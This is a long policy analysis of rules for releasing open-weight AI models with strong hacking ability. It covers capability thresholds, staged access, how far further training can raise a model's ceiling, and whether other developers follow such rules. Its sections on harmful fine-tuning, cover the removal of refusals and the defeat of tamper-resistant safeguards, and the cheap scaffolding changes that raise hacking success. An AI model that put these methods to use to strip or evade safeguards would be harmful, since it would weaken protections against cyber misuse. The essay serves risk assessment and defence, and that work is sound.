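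Two weeks looks short when so many vulnerabilities have not been publicly disclosed. Z.AI reported that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. According to My Big Plunge, the company had publicly disclosed only 53 of them, about 2%, by the announcement, while it notified the affected projects about the others. Some of the undisclosed flaws may already have been patched, but once the weights were public, an attacker could have used the same model to look for the rest.

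Two weeks is also short for independent testing. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after that model's release, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. Developers could lengthen the delay or give testers access earlier. CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 the same month Moonshot AI announced it, so outside testers with access can produce useful evidence within weeks. Thinking Machines adds that stages have to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

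How much a stage is worth depends on whether it could change the decision. Let *p* be the chance that publication would be disastrous, *q* the chance that the stage would reveal this, *L* the harm, *b* the benefit of publishing and *d* the cost of delay. If the stage never raises a false alarm, it improves the expected result by

*p* · *q* · (*L* − *b*) − *d*

With a benefit of 10, a harm of 100, an 8% chance of disaster and a 50% chance (*q*) of noticing in time, a restricted-access stage is worthwhile if the delay loses no more than 3.6 units of benefit. If nothing the developer could learn would stop the release, *q* is zero, and the stage is worthwhile only for the time it gives defenders.

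Another complaint is that vetting favours large security companies, which can pass a developer's checks more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. Z.AI made a similar argument against closed developers such as Anthropic, saying that advanced defensive tools should also reach open-source developers and small security teams. A case reported by Axios suggests that access matters to defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping.

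A developer can reduce the unfairness by setting aside places for small teams, publishing its criteria, or offering help that doesn't require access to the model, as Z.AI did when it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.AI also restricted the weights only temporarily, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A temporary restriction is fairer to outsiders in the long run, but when it ends, everyone loses the protection at once.

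The delay may also have been good marketing. Saying that a model is too dangerous to publish right away advertises how capable it is, and critics made the same accusation about GPT-2. Z.AI published its cyber scores together with the delay, and it was selling access to the model while customers could not yet run it themselves. The company had reason to want the revenue, since a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek called its commercial position "completely unsustainable". Investors did not seem impressed, as its shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement.

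A delay can be useful even if the motive is commercial, and the motive is hard to prove either way. Outsiders can more easily check whether the developer used the delay to test the model and act on the results. Z.AI could have answered the suspicion by publishing what its partners tested, what they found and what it changed as a result.

### Evidence that could change the final decision

The most useful evidence would come from outside teams that train the model by their own methods. The developer's own training took the example model from 6% to 36%, with T at 40%. If five skilled teams use hosted fine-tuning and all finish between 33% and 37%, the developer has good reason to lower *u* and publish the weights. If one team reaches 42%, the developer should withhold them, even though the model passed the developer's own test. The teams would need budgets close to B and the freedom to try their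 own recipes, which a service with strict limits on training might not allow.

Researchers with access to the weights could test any protection that the developer expects to last. For instance, if the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data and researchers restored the missing ability with a little fine-tuning, the case for publishing the weights would be much weaker. Removing the model's refusals would barely affect that case, because a careful developer already assumes that users will remove them.

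Monitored public use could reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to test. If users found a way to turn a harmless feature into a dangerous one, the developer could add it to the tests and measure the ceiling again. Finding no new misuse would be much weaker evidence, because a capable attacker who expects to get the weights in two weeks has little reason to experiment on a monitored service.

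Evidence about the outside world can favour either releasing the weights or keeping them restricted. Publication becomes safer as maintainers repair the flaws the model has found, so a developer could wait until a set share of the serious ones are fixed. Publication also adds less risk if another developer has meanwhile published an equally capable model, though this argument has the same drift problem as the baseline rule. Thinking Machines argues more broadly that a model too risky to open today may become less risky as defences improve.

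Z.AI announced the approximate length of its delay at the start. A fixed date is convenient for customers, but it pressures the developer to release the weights whatever the tests find. If the developer instead sets conditions, such as a maximum score for outside teams and a minimum share of repaired flaws, the restricted stage lasts until the model meets them, and outsiders can check whether it did. Thinking Machines plans to publish criteria for access and conditions for stopping as it learns from Inkling and later models.

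## The same four models under each rule

An invented example with four models shows where the three rules give different results. Each model is tested on the same hacking tasks. The threshold T is 50%, the baseline rule allows a margin of 3 points, and a training gap of 15 points or more triggers staged access. The best open agent scores 40% as shipped and 48% after the same further training as the new model. Model D comes out later, when the best open agent scores 52% as shipped and 58% after training.

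A careful developer using staged access would first check the ceiling against T. The "gap rule" in the table leaves out that check so that the choice between open weights and a staged release depends only on the gap. The numbers in brackets are the new model's lead over the open agent, in points.

| Model | S | C(B) | G | Threshold rule | Baseline rule, rival as shipped | Baseline rule, rival trained | Gap rule |
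|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 10 | Release | Release (−10) | Release (−18) | Release |
| B | 15% | 45% | 30 | Release | Withhold (+5) | Release (−3) | Stage |
| C | 50% | 55% | 5 | Withhold | Withhold (+15) | Withhold (+7) | Release |
| D | 35% | 52% | 17 | Withhold | Release (0) | Release (−6) | Stage |

Model A is a weak assistant that stays weak after further training. Its ceiling is 20 points below T and 10 points below an agent that anyone can already download, and its gap is modest.

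Model B is a poor agent as shipped but becomes a good one with further training. Its ceiling is 5 points below T, so it passes the threshold rule. Under the baseline rule, the result depends on whether B is compared with the open agent as shipped, which it beats by more than the margin, or with the trained version, which it trails. Its gap is twice the trigger, so under the gap rule the developer opens access in stages.

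Model C is the strongest of the four, yet it passes the gap rule because further training adds only 5 points to its score. The gap doesn't measure the level a model starts from. Model C already scores 50% as shipped, so its developer could tell without further training that it fails the threshold rule. Using the gap alone would also create a bad incentive. The developer of model B could do the agent training itself and ship the model at 45%. That would shrink the gap to almost nothing and let the model skip the stages, although the published weights would be more dangerous from the first day.

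Model D has nearly the same ceiling as C, but by the time it is ready for release, anyone can download an agent that scores 52% and can be trained to 58%. The developer still withholds D under the threshold rule because T hasn't changed. It publishes D under the baseline rule and releases it in stages under the gap rule, even though the stages would delay an ability that is already publicly available.

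### What withholding model D would achieve

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment. The paper compares four policies, from hosted access to weights with minimal restrictions, in a mathematical model of how soon attackers and defenders would find an adequate substitute for a model that a developer holds back. If the most capable attackers already have a substitute, as they might when D comes out, withholding D costs them nothing and deprives defenders of a tool. Publishing it with ordinary safeguards is then better than hosting it if

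Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ · ΔI

Here Δb is the yearly gain in general benefits such as privacy and competition, Δh is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent each year, and Δm is the extra yearly misuse by casual attackers. ΔI is the one-time loss from publishing weights that nobody can recall, and ρ is the discount rate. With Commey's illustrative values, the general benefits are worth 0.26 units a year, casual misuse does 0.21 units of harm, and the right-hand side is 0.13. Publication is therefore better only if defenders prevent at least 0.08 units of harm a year. The values are assumptions, but the inequality shows that D isn't an easy case for release even when the strongest attackers gain nothing from it.

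The baseline rule uses a single score O for every attacker, so it can understate what a model adds for casual attackers. According to Commey, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, for Kimi K3. If the rival that scores 52% needs similar hardware and D runs on one accelerator, D adds nothing for a well-funded group, but most of its ability may be new to someone with a single machine.

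The threshold rule can also depend on what other tools exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a capability threshold as a level at which access would make severe harm significantly easier "relative to existing tools". The researchers expect thresholds to change as society adapts. On that definition, a T that a committee chose when open agents scored 40% could be out of date once they score 52%, and raising it could allow D's release. But a developer who raises T every time rivals improve is applying a slower version of the baseline rule, with the same problem of small steps adding up.

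Each of the four models passes at least one rule, so a developer has to choose the rule and decide whether to train the rivals before seeing any scores. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the same advice about capability thresholds.

### When the test misses part of the gain

The verdicts so far take the measured ceilings at face value. Suppose instead that the developer's training found only three quarters of the gain that a better team could achieve. Model B's measured gain of 30 points would then stand for a real gain of 40, and its true ceiling would be 55%, not 45%. The formula for the worst plausible ceiling under staged access covers this case. If *f* is the fraction of the attainable gain that the test finds, it becomes

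S + G / *f*

The next table applies *f* = ¾ to all four models and to the open agents, whose true ceilings become 50.7% at first and 60% by the time D comes out.

| Model | Measured ceiling | True ceiling | True lead over the trained open agent | Verdicts that change from release to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 33.3% | −17.3 | None |
| B | 45% | 55.0% | +4.3 | Threshold rule; baseline rule with trained rival |
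| C | 55% | 56.7% | +6.0 | None |
| D | 52% | 57.7% | −2.3 | Baseline rule with rival as shipped |

Testing the open agent with the same imperfect method doesn't cancel the error. B gets 30 of its measured points from training and the open agent gets only 8, so the same proportional shortfall understates B's ability by much more. Correcting for the shortfall moves B from 3 points behind the open agent to 4.3 points ahead.

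A developer can work out in advance how much of the attainable gain the test has to find. A model that measures below T really reaches T if *f* is at most G / (T − S). For A that limit is 10/30, so A would still be below T even if the test missed almost two thirds of the gain. For B it is 30/35, so publishing B is a mistake unless the developer found more than about 86% of the gain.

The gap rule's verdicts stay the same with the corrected numbers. The developer stages B under this rule without needing to know that B's true ceiling is 55%, which is the best argument for including the gap in a release decision.

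Some tests could miss far more than a quarter. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, which removes refusals but isn't designed to add skill as an agent. If B was a clumsy agent that rarely refused, this kind of test would put its ceiling close to 15%. The measured gap would be close to zero, so B would pass all three rules.

Developers can allow for error by leaving a safety margin below T. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this margin as especially necessary for models that a developer intends to publish. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code that companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act, requires an "appropriate" margin for models with systemic risk. The margin must account for tests that fail to bring out a model's full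 ability and for improvements after the assessment, but the chapter doesn't specify a size.

A flat margin of 10 points would lower the limit in the example from 50% to 40% and stop model B. It would also stop a model that further training takes from 44% to 45%, even though that model has almost no gain to understate. A margin equal to one third of the measured gain would stop only B.

Published safety policies can be vague about how later improvements to a model enter a company's assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% on this point. The company referred to a "safety buffer" but, according to the review, should give more detail on the enhancements and forecasts behind it.

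### Combined rules

Developers can combine the rules so that one makes up for another's weakness. The table shows the results of applying four combinations to the measured scores. The baseline tests compare each model with rivals given equal training. The worst plausible ceiling assumes that the test found three quarters of the gain.

| Combined rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at T, then baseline test | Release | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
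| Cap at T, then stages if the worst plausible ceiling reaches T | Release | Stage | Withhold | Withhold |
| Cap at T, then baseline test, then stages as above | Release | Stage | Withhold | Withhold |
| Cap at T, with an exemption for models that add nothing | Release | Release | Withhold | Release |

#### A cap and a baseline test

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. The combination gives up protection against measurement error, since B passes both tests on scores that understate it.

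The baseline test can also block harmless models. If the best open agent reached only 25% after training, A would exceed the 3-point margin and fail, even though it is 20 points short of T. If danger begins at T, blocking models below T adds no safety. The test protects against T being set too high. A milder version would therefore open access in stages, instead of withholding the weights, when a model fails only the baseline test.

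#### A cap and stages

This combination treats B more cautiously but delays access for legitimate users. It also requires a guess at *f*, and it still keeps D from the public even though a stronger agent is already available.

The delay may not give defenders much of a head start. Commey derives the chance that a vetted defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out:

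μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers acquire substitutes, and τ is the length of the restricted stage in years. With the paper's illustrative rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year, a two-week stage succeeds about 9% of the time and a one-year stage about 70%. Nobody has measured these rates, but if they are roughly right, the main use of a short stage for B would be to let outside teams check its ceiling.

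The EU code is close to this combination. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, apply the safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They can also stage access, for instance by withholding the weights at first. The code uses a baseline comparison for a different purpose, exempting a model from its theft-prevention rules if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. That exemption fits badly with staged access, which depends on the weights not leaking. B and D as shipped both score far below the open agent, and the exemption clause doesn't mention further training.

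#### All three tests

Adding a baseline test to a cap and stages doesn't change the verdicts on these four models, but it would catch a model well below T that was far ahead of its rivals. The developer has to set T, the margin, the training budget and *f*, and must train the rivals as well. That is a lot of testing for a small company, and critics can dispute the choice of each number.

Tse and colleagues' framework includes all three elements. If T is one of its red lines, the developer suspends D's release regardless of what its rivals have published.

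#### A cap with an exemption

Allowing the release of models that add nothing solves the problem with D, but it gives up the fixed limit. Even C would pass if it were released at the same time as D, because its 55% ceiling would be 3 points below the trained rival's. The developer would then be publishing weights it had earlier judged too dangerous.

The exemption is easier to defend if the rival has had equal training and is as easy to run as the new model. Otherwise, a rival that only a few organisations can run would excuse releasing the new model to everyone.

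### Choosing between the combinations

Commey also tested which policy was best under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey used narrower or wider ranges of assumptions, the share for hosted access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3%.

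Hosted access was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least casual misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. None of the combined rules measures how many casual attackers a release would newly enable, but a developer would need at least a rough estimate of that number to decide about model D.

The answer can also change after the decision, for example if open agents improve while a developer is holding C back. Commey recommends writing down in advance what would reopen a decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs or a failure to deploy promised protections. Companies that follow the EU code must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. For open weights, these conditions are most useful while access is still restricted, since a developer releasing B in stages can keep it restricted for longer if outside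 teams push the model past 50%.

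## How far a pre-release test can miss the real ceiling

All three release rules depend on estimating C(B) before the weights are public. In the four-model example, a test that missed a quarter of the attainable gain reversed the threshold rule's result for model B. Finding out how much real tests miss requires looking at what happened when people trained real models further.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

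Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. According to Z.AI's model card, both use the same base model, the version produced by the long first stage of training on text. Z.AI credits all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason and act as an agent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in points |
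|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete hard tasks at a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% | 23.7 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 30.0 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Exploit software flaws | 4.5% | 15.0% | 10.5 |
| CyberGym | Find vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 7.3 |

Z.AI reports ExploitGym results as the number of tasks solved, 39 for GLM-5.2 and 130 for GLM-5.3, and the percentages assume 869 tasks for both models. The CyberGym gain looks small partly because GLM-5.2 already solved most of that test. GLM-5.3 failed about a third fewer tasks than GLM-5.2 on CyberGym and a quarter fewer on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

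GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at release was 30 points below what Z.AI got from the same base two months later. This is strong evidence that further training can add a lot to a model that is already a good agent, but weaker evidence about what an outsider could do. Z.AI had its own data, software and staff, and it doesn't disclose its training budget. If the post-training cost tens of millions of dollars, the adversary in OpenAI's study, who had a seven-figure budget, could not have repeated it. Outsiders also start from the finished GLM-5.2, while Z.AI may have started from an earlier version.

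The scores are mostly Z.AI's own, and its notes describe the test settings for GLM-5.3 in much more detail than those for GLM-5.2. Outside results are consistent with them, though. AISI and CAISI also measured 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview in complete exploits. Some of the gain could be memorization, since Irregular found GLM-5.3 recalling original code in Irregular's own tests. Because the two models share a base, any extra memorization must have come from the post-training data.

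CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as shipped. The pair therefore shows how large a gap can be, but there was no pre-release estimate of the ceiling to compare with the result.

### Why OpenAI found so little

OpenAI made such an estimate for gpt-oss, and its cybersecurity training added almost nothing. There are at least three possible reasons, with different implications for other developers.

Wallace and colleagues think the model's earlier training as an agent had already produced most of the possible improvement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, gives this some support. One more stage of reinforcement learning on code repair raised that model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 points in one scaffold, from 41.9%, and by 1.0 point in another, from 49.8%.

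But GLM-5.2 was also a well-trained agent, and so was the Kimi model that Surge AI improved. There is also some direct evidence that gpt-oss had room to improve. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) compares gpt-oss-120b with a coding agent trained by researchers at the cloud company Nebius. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b solved 22.8% of the tasks per attempt and 58.4% at least once in ten attempts. The Nebius agent also solved 58.4% in ten attempts, but it solved 39.0% per attempt. So gpt-oss could solve as many tasks in ten attempts but was much less reliable, a weakness that agent training often fixes. A scaffold that suited gpt-oss better might have closed some of the gap without any training.

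A second possible reason is the budget. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure sum, but what OpenAI spent on each run is unknown. Z.AI's spending is also unknown, so the two can't be compared. Surge AI got its gain with only 64 processors, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The choice of tasks seems the most likely reason. OpenAI trained the model on only 264 hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues describe their data as small and incomplete, with good coverage of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Training on this data was unlikely to fix the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back as an agent. Nvidia's result fits this explanation. Its extra training rewarded repairs made in a single reply, without running commands, and the improvement shrank when the model had to work as an agent.

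GLM-5.3 is also larger, with 753 billion parameters to gpt-oss-120b's roughly 120 billion, and a year of progress in training methods separates the two efforts. Training gpt-oss on a large set of long, varied tasks and then repeating the hacking challenges would settle the matter.

### What small budgets can buy

Some gains cost very little. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, using eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which cost less than $36. They tested it on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% in a single attempt. Within the budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to that baseline.

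Wei and colleagues got most of their gain from how they ran the model, and little from training it. More attempts and longer attempts both helped, but letting the model revise its own instructions after each failure helped most. Changes of this kind work best when a target can be reset after each failure, and are much less useful against a live system that locks accounts. They also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it then did better on puzzles it had not seen. Training it for twice as long made its answers less varied, so it did worse when it had many attempts.

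High-school puzzles are easy, and the same $36 would probably bring a much smaller gain on a professional test. The result still exposes a problem with how most evaluators would measure C(B). If they fix the scaffold and the number of attempts and spend the whole budget on training, they miss what an attacker gains by spending the money on running the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots success against this spending. It counts a hacking challenge as solved at a given budget only if the model's token costs stayed within that budget, and the success rate climbs steadily as the budget rises. On defensive investigations, however, the strongest models were close to their best after about 20 tool calls.

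There is much more evidence on coding, because companies and universities openly compete to turn open models into software agents. Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was writing badly formatted commands that the scaffold could not run. Training it on 6,548 of its own successful runs raised the score to 20.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. They used a cluster of 128 Nvidia H200 processors. They also collected before-and-after scores from other projects, some of which appear below.

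| Agent | Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 11.4% | 39.0% | 27.6 |
| DeepSWE-32B (a model, not the benchmark of that name) | Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 42.2% | 19.2 |
| SkyRL-Agent-14B | Qwen3-14B | 18.0% | 21.6% | 3.6 |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.4% | 38.0% | 31.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14.3% | 40.2% | 25.9 |
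| R2EGym-Agent-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 34.4% | 27.4 |
| SWE-Gym-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6 |

The last four agents began as the same model, but their measured gaps range from 13.6 to 31.6 points. Their starting scores also differ, because each team used its own scaffold.

We can use these projects to estimate *f*, the fraction of the attainable gain that a test finds. In August 2025, the best result that Golubev and colleagues listed for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was 40.2%. Six months later, Song and colleagues reached 61.4% with the same starting model. If the model's starting score is 7%, the attainable gain is at least 54.4 points. An evaluator using the best recipe listed in August 2025 would have found 33.2 of those points, so *f* is about 0.61. An evaluator using SWE-Gym's recipe would have found 13.6, so *f* is 0.25. Both estimates are too high if somebody later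 beats 61.4%. They also come from coding, and *f* could be quite different for hacking.

Costs have also fallen. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that scores 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Generating the data and training the model took 40 GPU-days, or about $2,000. The paper reports that its method matches two earlier projects at 1/26 and 1/57 of their cost. A budget that bought a mediocre agent in early 2025 could therefore buy a good one a year later, starting from weights that had been public all along.

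Companies with more money can add training stages that a pre-release test may leave out. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model from the open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued the model's pretraining on a large body of mostly code before starting reinforcement learning. It found on a smaller Qwen model that this extra pretraining improved the results of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did not include extra pretraining.

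### Safeguards under continued training

A developer could also try to lower the ceiling by building in safeguards that make harmful fine-tuning fail. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 such defences and tested six of them on four small open models. They applied the same harmful fine-tuning to each protected model and to an unprotected copy for three passes through the data, and measured the models at 21 points during the process.

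In all 72 runs on protected models, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one of the four models, at the most aggressive training setting, all six protected versions finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, about as early as it did without a defence.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to how developers build the defences. Some defences make a model resist small changes to its weights, some train it against a short simulated attack, and others try to make harmful training damage its general ability. Each assumes a limit on how far the attacker will go, which nobody can enforce after release.

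One defence held on one model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. That protected model was worse at ordinary tasks from the start, scoring 0.425 on general ability against 0.664 for the unprotected version. In some other runs the attack succeeded only by making the model less capable, which is a partial success for the defence. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study, including a single run for each setting and one set of training data. The study measures how useful the models' answers to harmful requests were, so it mainly covers the part of the gap that comes from refusals and provides little evidence about skill as an agent.

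Most of these defences would change C(B) only at small budgets, if at all. A developer who follows the threshold rule and adds one still has to measure the ceiling, using more training than the defence was designed to resist. Otherwise, the developer may record a lower C(B) and publish weights whose real ceiling has barely changed.

Developers can also filter the original training data, so that an attacker has to supply what is missing. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can give more durable protection when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It protects much less against general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, and against knowledge of narrow scientific topics. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. A developer may not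 discover that a filter failed until a long training run has finished, and fixing the problem may mean starting again.

Filtering would do little about a gap in agent skill. Z.AI's gains came from post-training, and many of the skills that make a model better at software engineering also help it exploit flaws. No filter can remove those skills from the base model without ruining it for ordinary programming.

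### Allowing for the error

#### A margin with a minimum

The formula for the worst plausible ceiling, S + G / *f*, gives the margin a developer needs below T. The measured ceiling has to be lower than T by at least

G · (1/*f* − 1)

The margin is about 0.64 times the measured gap when *f* is 0.61, and three times the gap when *f* is 0.25. Model A from the earlier example has a shipped score of 20% and a measured gap of 10 points, so its worst plausible ceiling is 36.4% in the first case and 60% in the second. With T at 50%, even the weak assistant would fail if its developer's recipe fell as far short of later ones as SWE-Gym's did.

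A proportional margin breaks down when the test finds almost nothing. Suppose a model scores 24% as shipped and the developer's training adds 2 points, but another team could add 30. Even with *f* at 0.25, the formula gives a worst plausible ceiling of 32%, when the real one is 54%. Developers can guard against this by assuming a minimum gain, *g₀*, taken from what others have achieved with comparable models:

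S + max(G / *f*, *g₀*)

If *g₀* is 20 points, the worst plausible ceiling for this model is 44%, which is still too low but much closer to the real ceiling. The drawback is that the minimum also blocks strong models that further training can't improve. A developer should be able to lower the minimum by showing that several different training recipes failed to improve the model. One failed recipe, such as OpenAI's training on a set of hacking challenges, shouldn't be enough.

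#### Scores plotted against budget

A single value of C(B) doesn't show whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. Wei and colleagues plot performance against compute for each kind of change. They recommend that evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and provide evidence that it has. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and general ability as training continues. They cite advice, from research on attacks against image classifiers and other models, to check that doubling the attacker's effort no longer helps.

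Suppose a model scores 20% after $1,000 of training, 26% after $10,000 and 32% after $100,000. It gains 6 points for every tenfold increase in spending. If that continues, it will reach 38% at $1 million and a threshold of 40% at about $2.2 million. Readers could not see this trend if the developer reported only the 32% score.

A model whose score levels off during further training may not have reached its limit. In the experiment by Golubev and colleagues, the score began to level off at about 36%. They then let the model work with more text and take twice as many turns, and gave it harder problems, and the score rose to 39.0%. A software problem can also be mistaken for the model's limit. Midway through training, an update to the program that generated the model's attempts changed some default settings, and performance fell after 5 to 10 rounds until the team noticed and restored the old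 behaviour.

Evaluators need separate curves for different recipes, and separate curves for money spent on training and money spent on using the model. The highest point across all the curves is the best available estimate of the ceiling.

#### Repeating the test

The weights stay the same after release, but the ceiling within a given budget keeps rising as training gets cheaper and better. The skill assumed in B is also getting easier to obtain. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can improve another model by training it, and Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on it, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. As agents do more of this work, groups without specialists can get results that used to require them.

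Testing a model again after its weights are published can show defenders what to prepare for and correct the baseline O for the next model, though it can't bring the weights back. If access is still being expanded in stages, a new test can also change the release decision. Reasons to test again include a published recipe that clearly beats the one the evaluator used, a large fall in training costs, and a successor built on the same base that scores much higher. GLM-5.3 would have been a reason to retest GLM-5.2.

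Evaluators can check their recipe cheaply by running it on a reference model that many teams have trained. If it takes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 45% when the best published result is 61.4%, they know roughly how far behind they are and can adjust *f* before testing anything new. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a small, careful experiment of this kind. Each training run on a 9-billion-parameter model took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or roughly $340 to $800 at two dollars an hour. The paper fixed its set of 100 development tasks in advance, scored the models on other tasks and averaged the results over three runs. An evaluator who did the same could tell whether a new recipe was better or had scored higher by chance.

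## Whether a release rule works when other developers ignore it

Even if a developer carefully measures how capable further training could make a model and withholds the weights, users may get an equally capable model from another company a few weeks later. The effect of withholding the weights therefore depends largely on how many other developers do the same and how soon a substitute appears.

### How few developers run the tests

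*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues for the research institute RAND, reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the risks specific to published weights. It proposes four practices for evaluating open models. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

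The result combines four practices, so it doesn't give the share of developers who train a model further before release. It also counts weak and strong model families equally, though light testing may be reasonable for a model far behind the frontier. The review period ended before the releases of GLM-5.3 and Inkling, which Thinking Machines had put through a fine-tuning study. Even so, any rule that needs a careful pre-release test currently binds very few developers.

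Developers have also been slow to add tamper-resistant safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists none for Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1. The missing measurements are probably the more serious failing, since continued training defeats most such safeguards.

Cost is part of the explanation. Casper and colleagues point out that the computing power needed for fine-tuning makes these tests hard to run across thousands of models. That is an obstacle for an outside body trying to cover the whole field, but a weaker excuse for a developer with one model to test, because a run like Surge AI's, on 64 processors, costs little compared with training a trillion-parameter model.

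### What one developer's restraint buys

A developer that withholds a model's weights can give defenders time to prepare, even if other developers later publish theirs. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, and Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 about 20 weeks later. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic and are judging their own company's decision, call the period between the two a head start for defenders. The head start also depended on OpenAI not publishing the weights of GPT-5.5. AISI saw a similarly large jump in cyber ability in that model in April, so publishing its weights then would have left defenders with almost no head start.

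The more developers ignore the rule, the sooner one of them is likely to publish a comparable model. A simple calculation assumes that *k* such developers each publish a comparable model at random times, independently of one another and on average once a year. The expected wait for the first is then 12/*k* months.

| Developers who ignore the rule | Expected wait for a substitute | Extra wait if one of them adopts the rule |
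|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 months | 0.6 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | No substitute appears |

When one of *k* developers without a release rule adopts one, the extra wait is 12/(*k*(*k* − 1)) months. The first developers to adopt a rule therefore add little delay, and most of the benefit comes only when nearly everyone has joined. A developer has a much better reason to go first if it expects others to follow.

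Real developers are less interchangeable than this. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored far above Kimi K3, a leading open rival. No other open-weight developer seems to have had an equivalent ready, so a delay much longer than two weeks would probably have kept that level of skill out of open-weight models for longer. Holding back a model delays the spread of its capabilities most when its developer has a clear lead.

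#### Whether others follow

Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3 is the best recent sign that a norm might spread. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote one observer who saw the company's precautions as evidence that open-weight risk management in China is becoming "more sophisticated". But this was a single short delay, and Z.AI still published the weights. Axios described a wider pattern in August, with American labs slowing some releases over security while Chinese labs pressed ahead and tuned their open models for cyber tasks.

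Competition can also weaken commitments that a company has already made. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also quotes the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place".

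Anthropic's recent plans show the same difference between what a company will do alone and what it wants everyone to do. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a highly capable new model to help build later ones, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. The wait applies to internal research, not the release of weights, but the incentive is the same. Anthropic has also acted alone by postponing the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the protection of its weights.

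#### Whether users just move elsewhere

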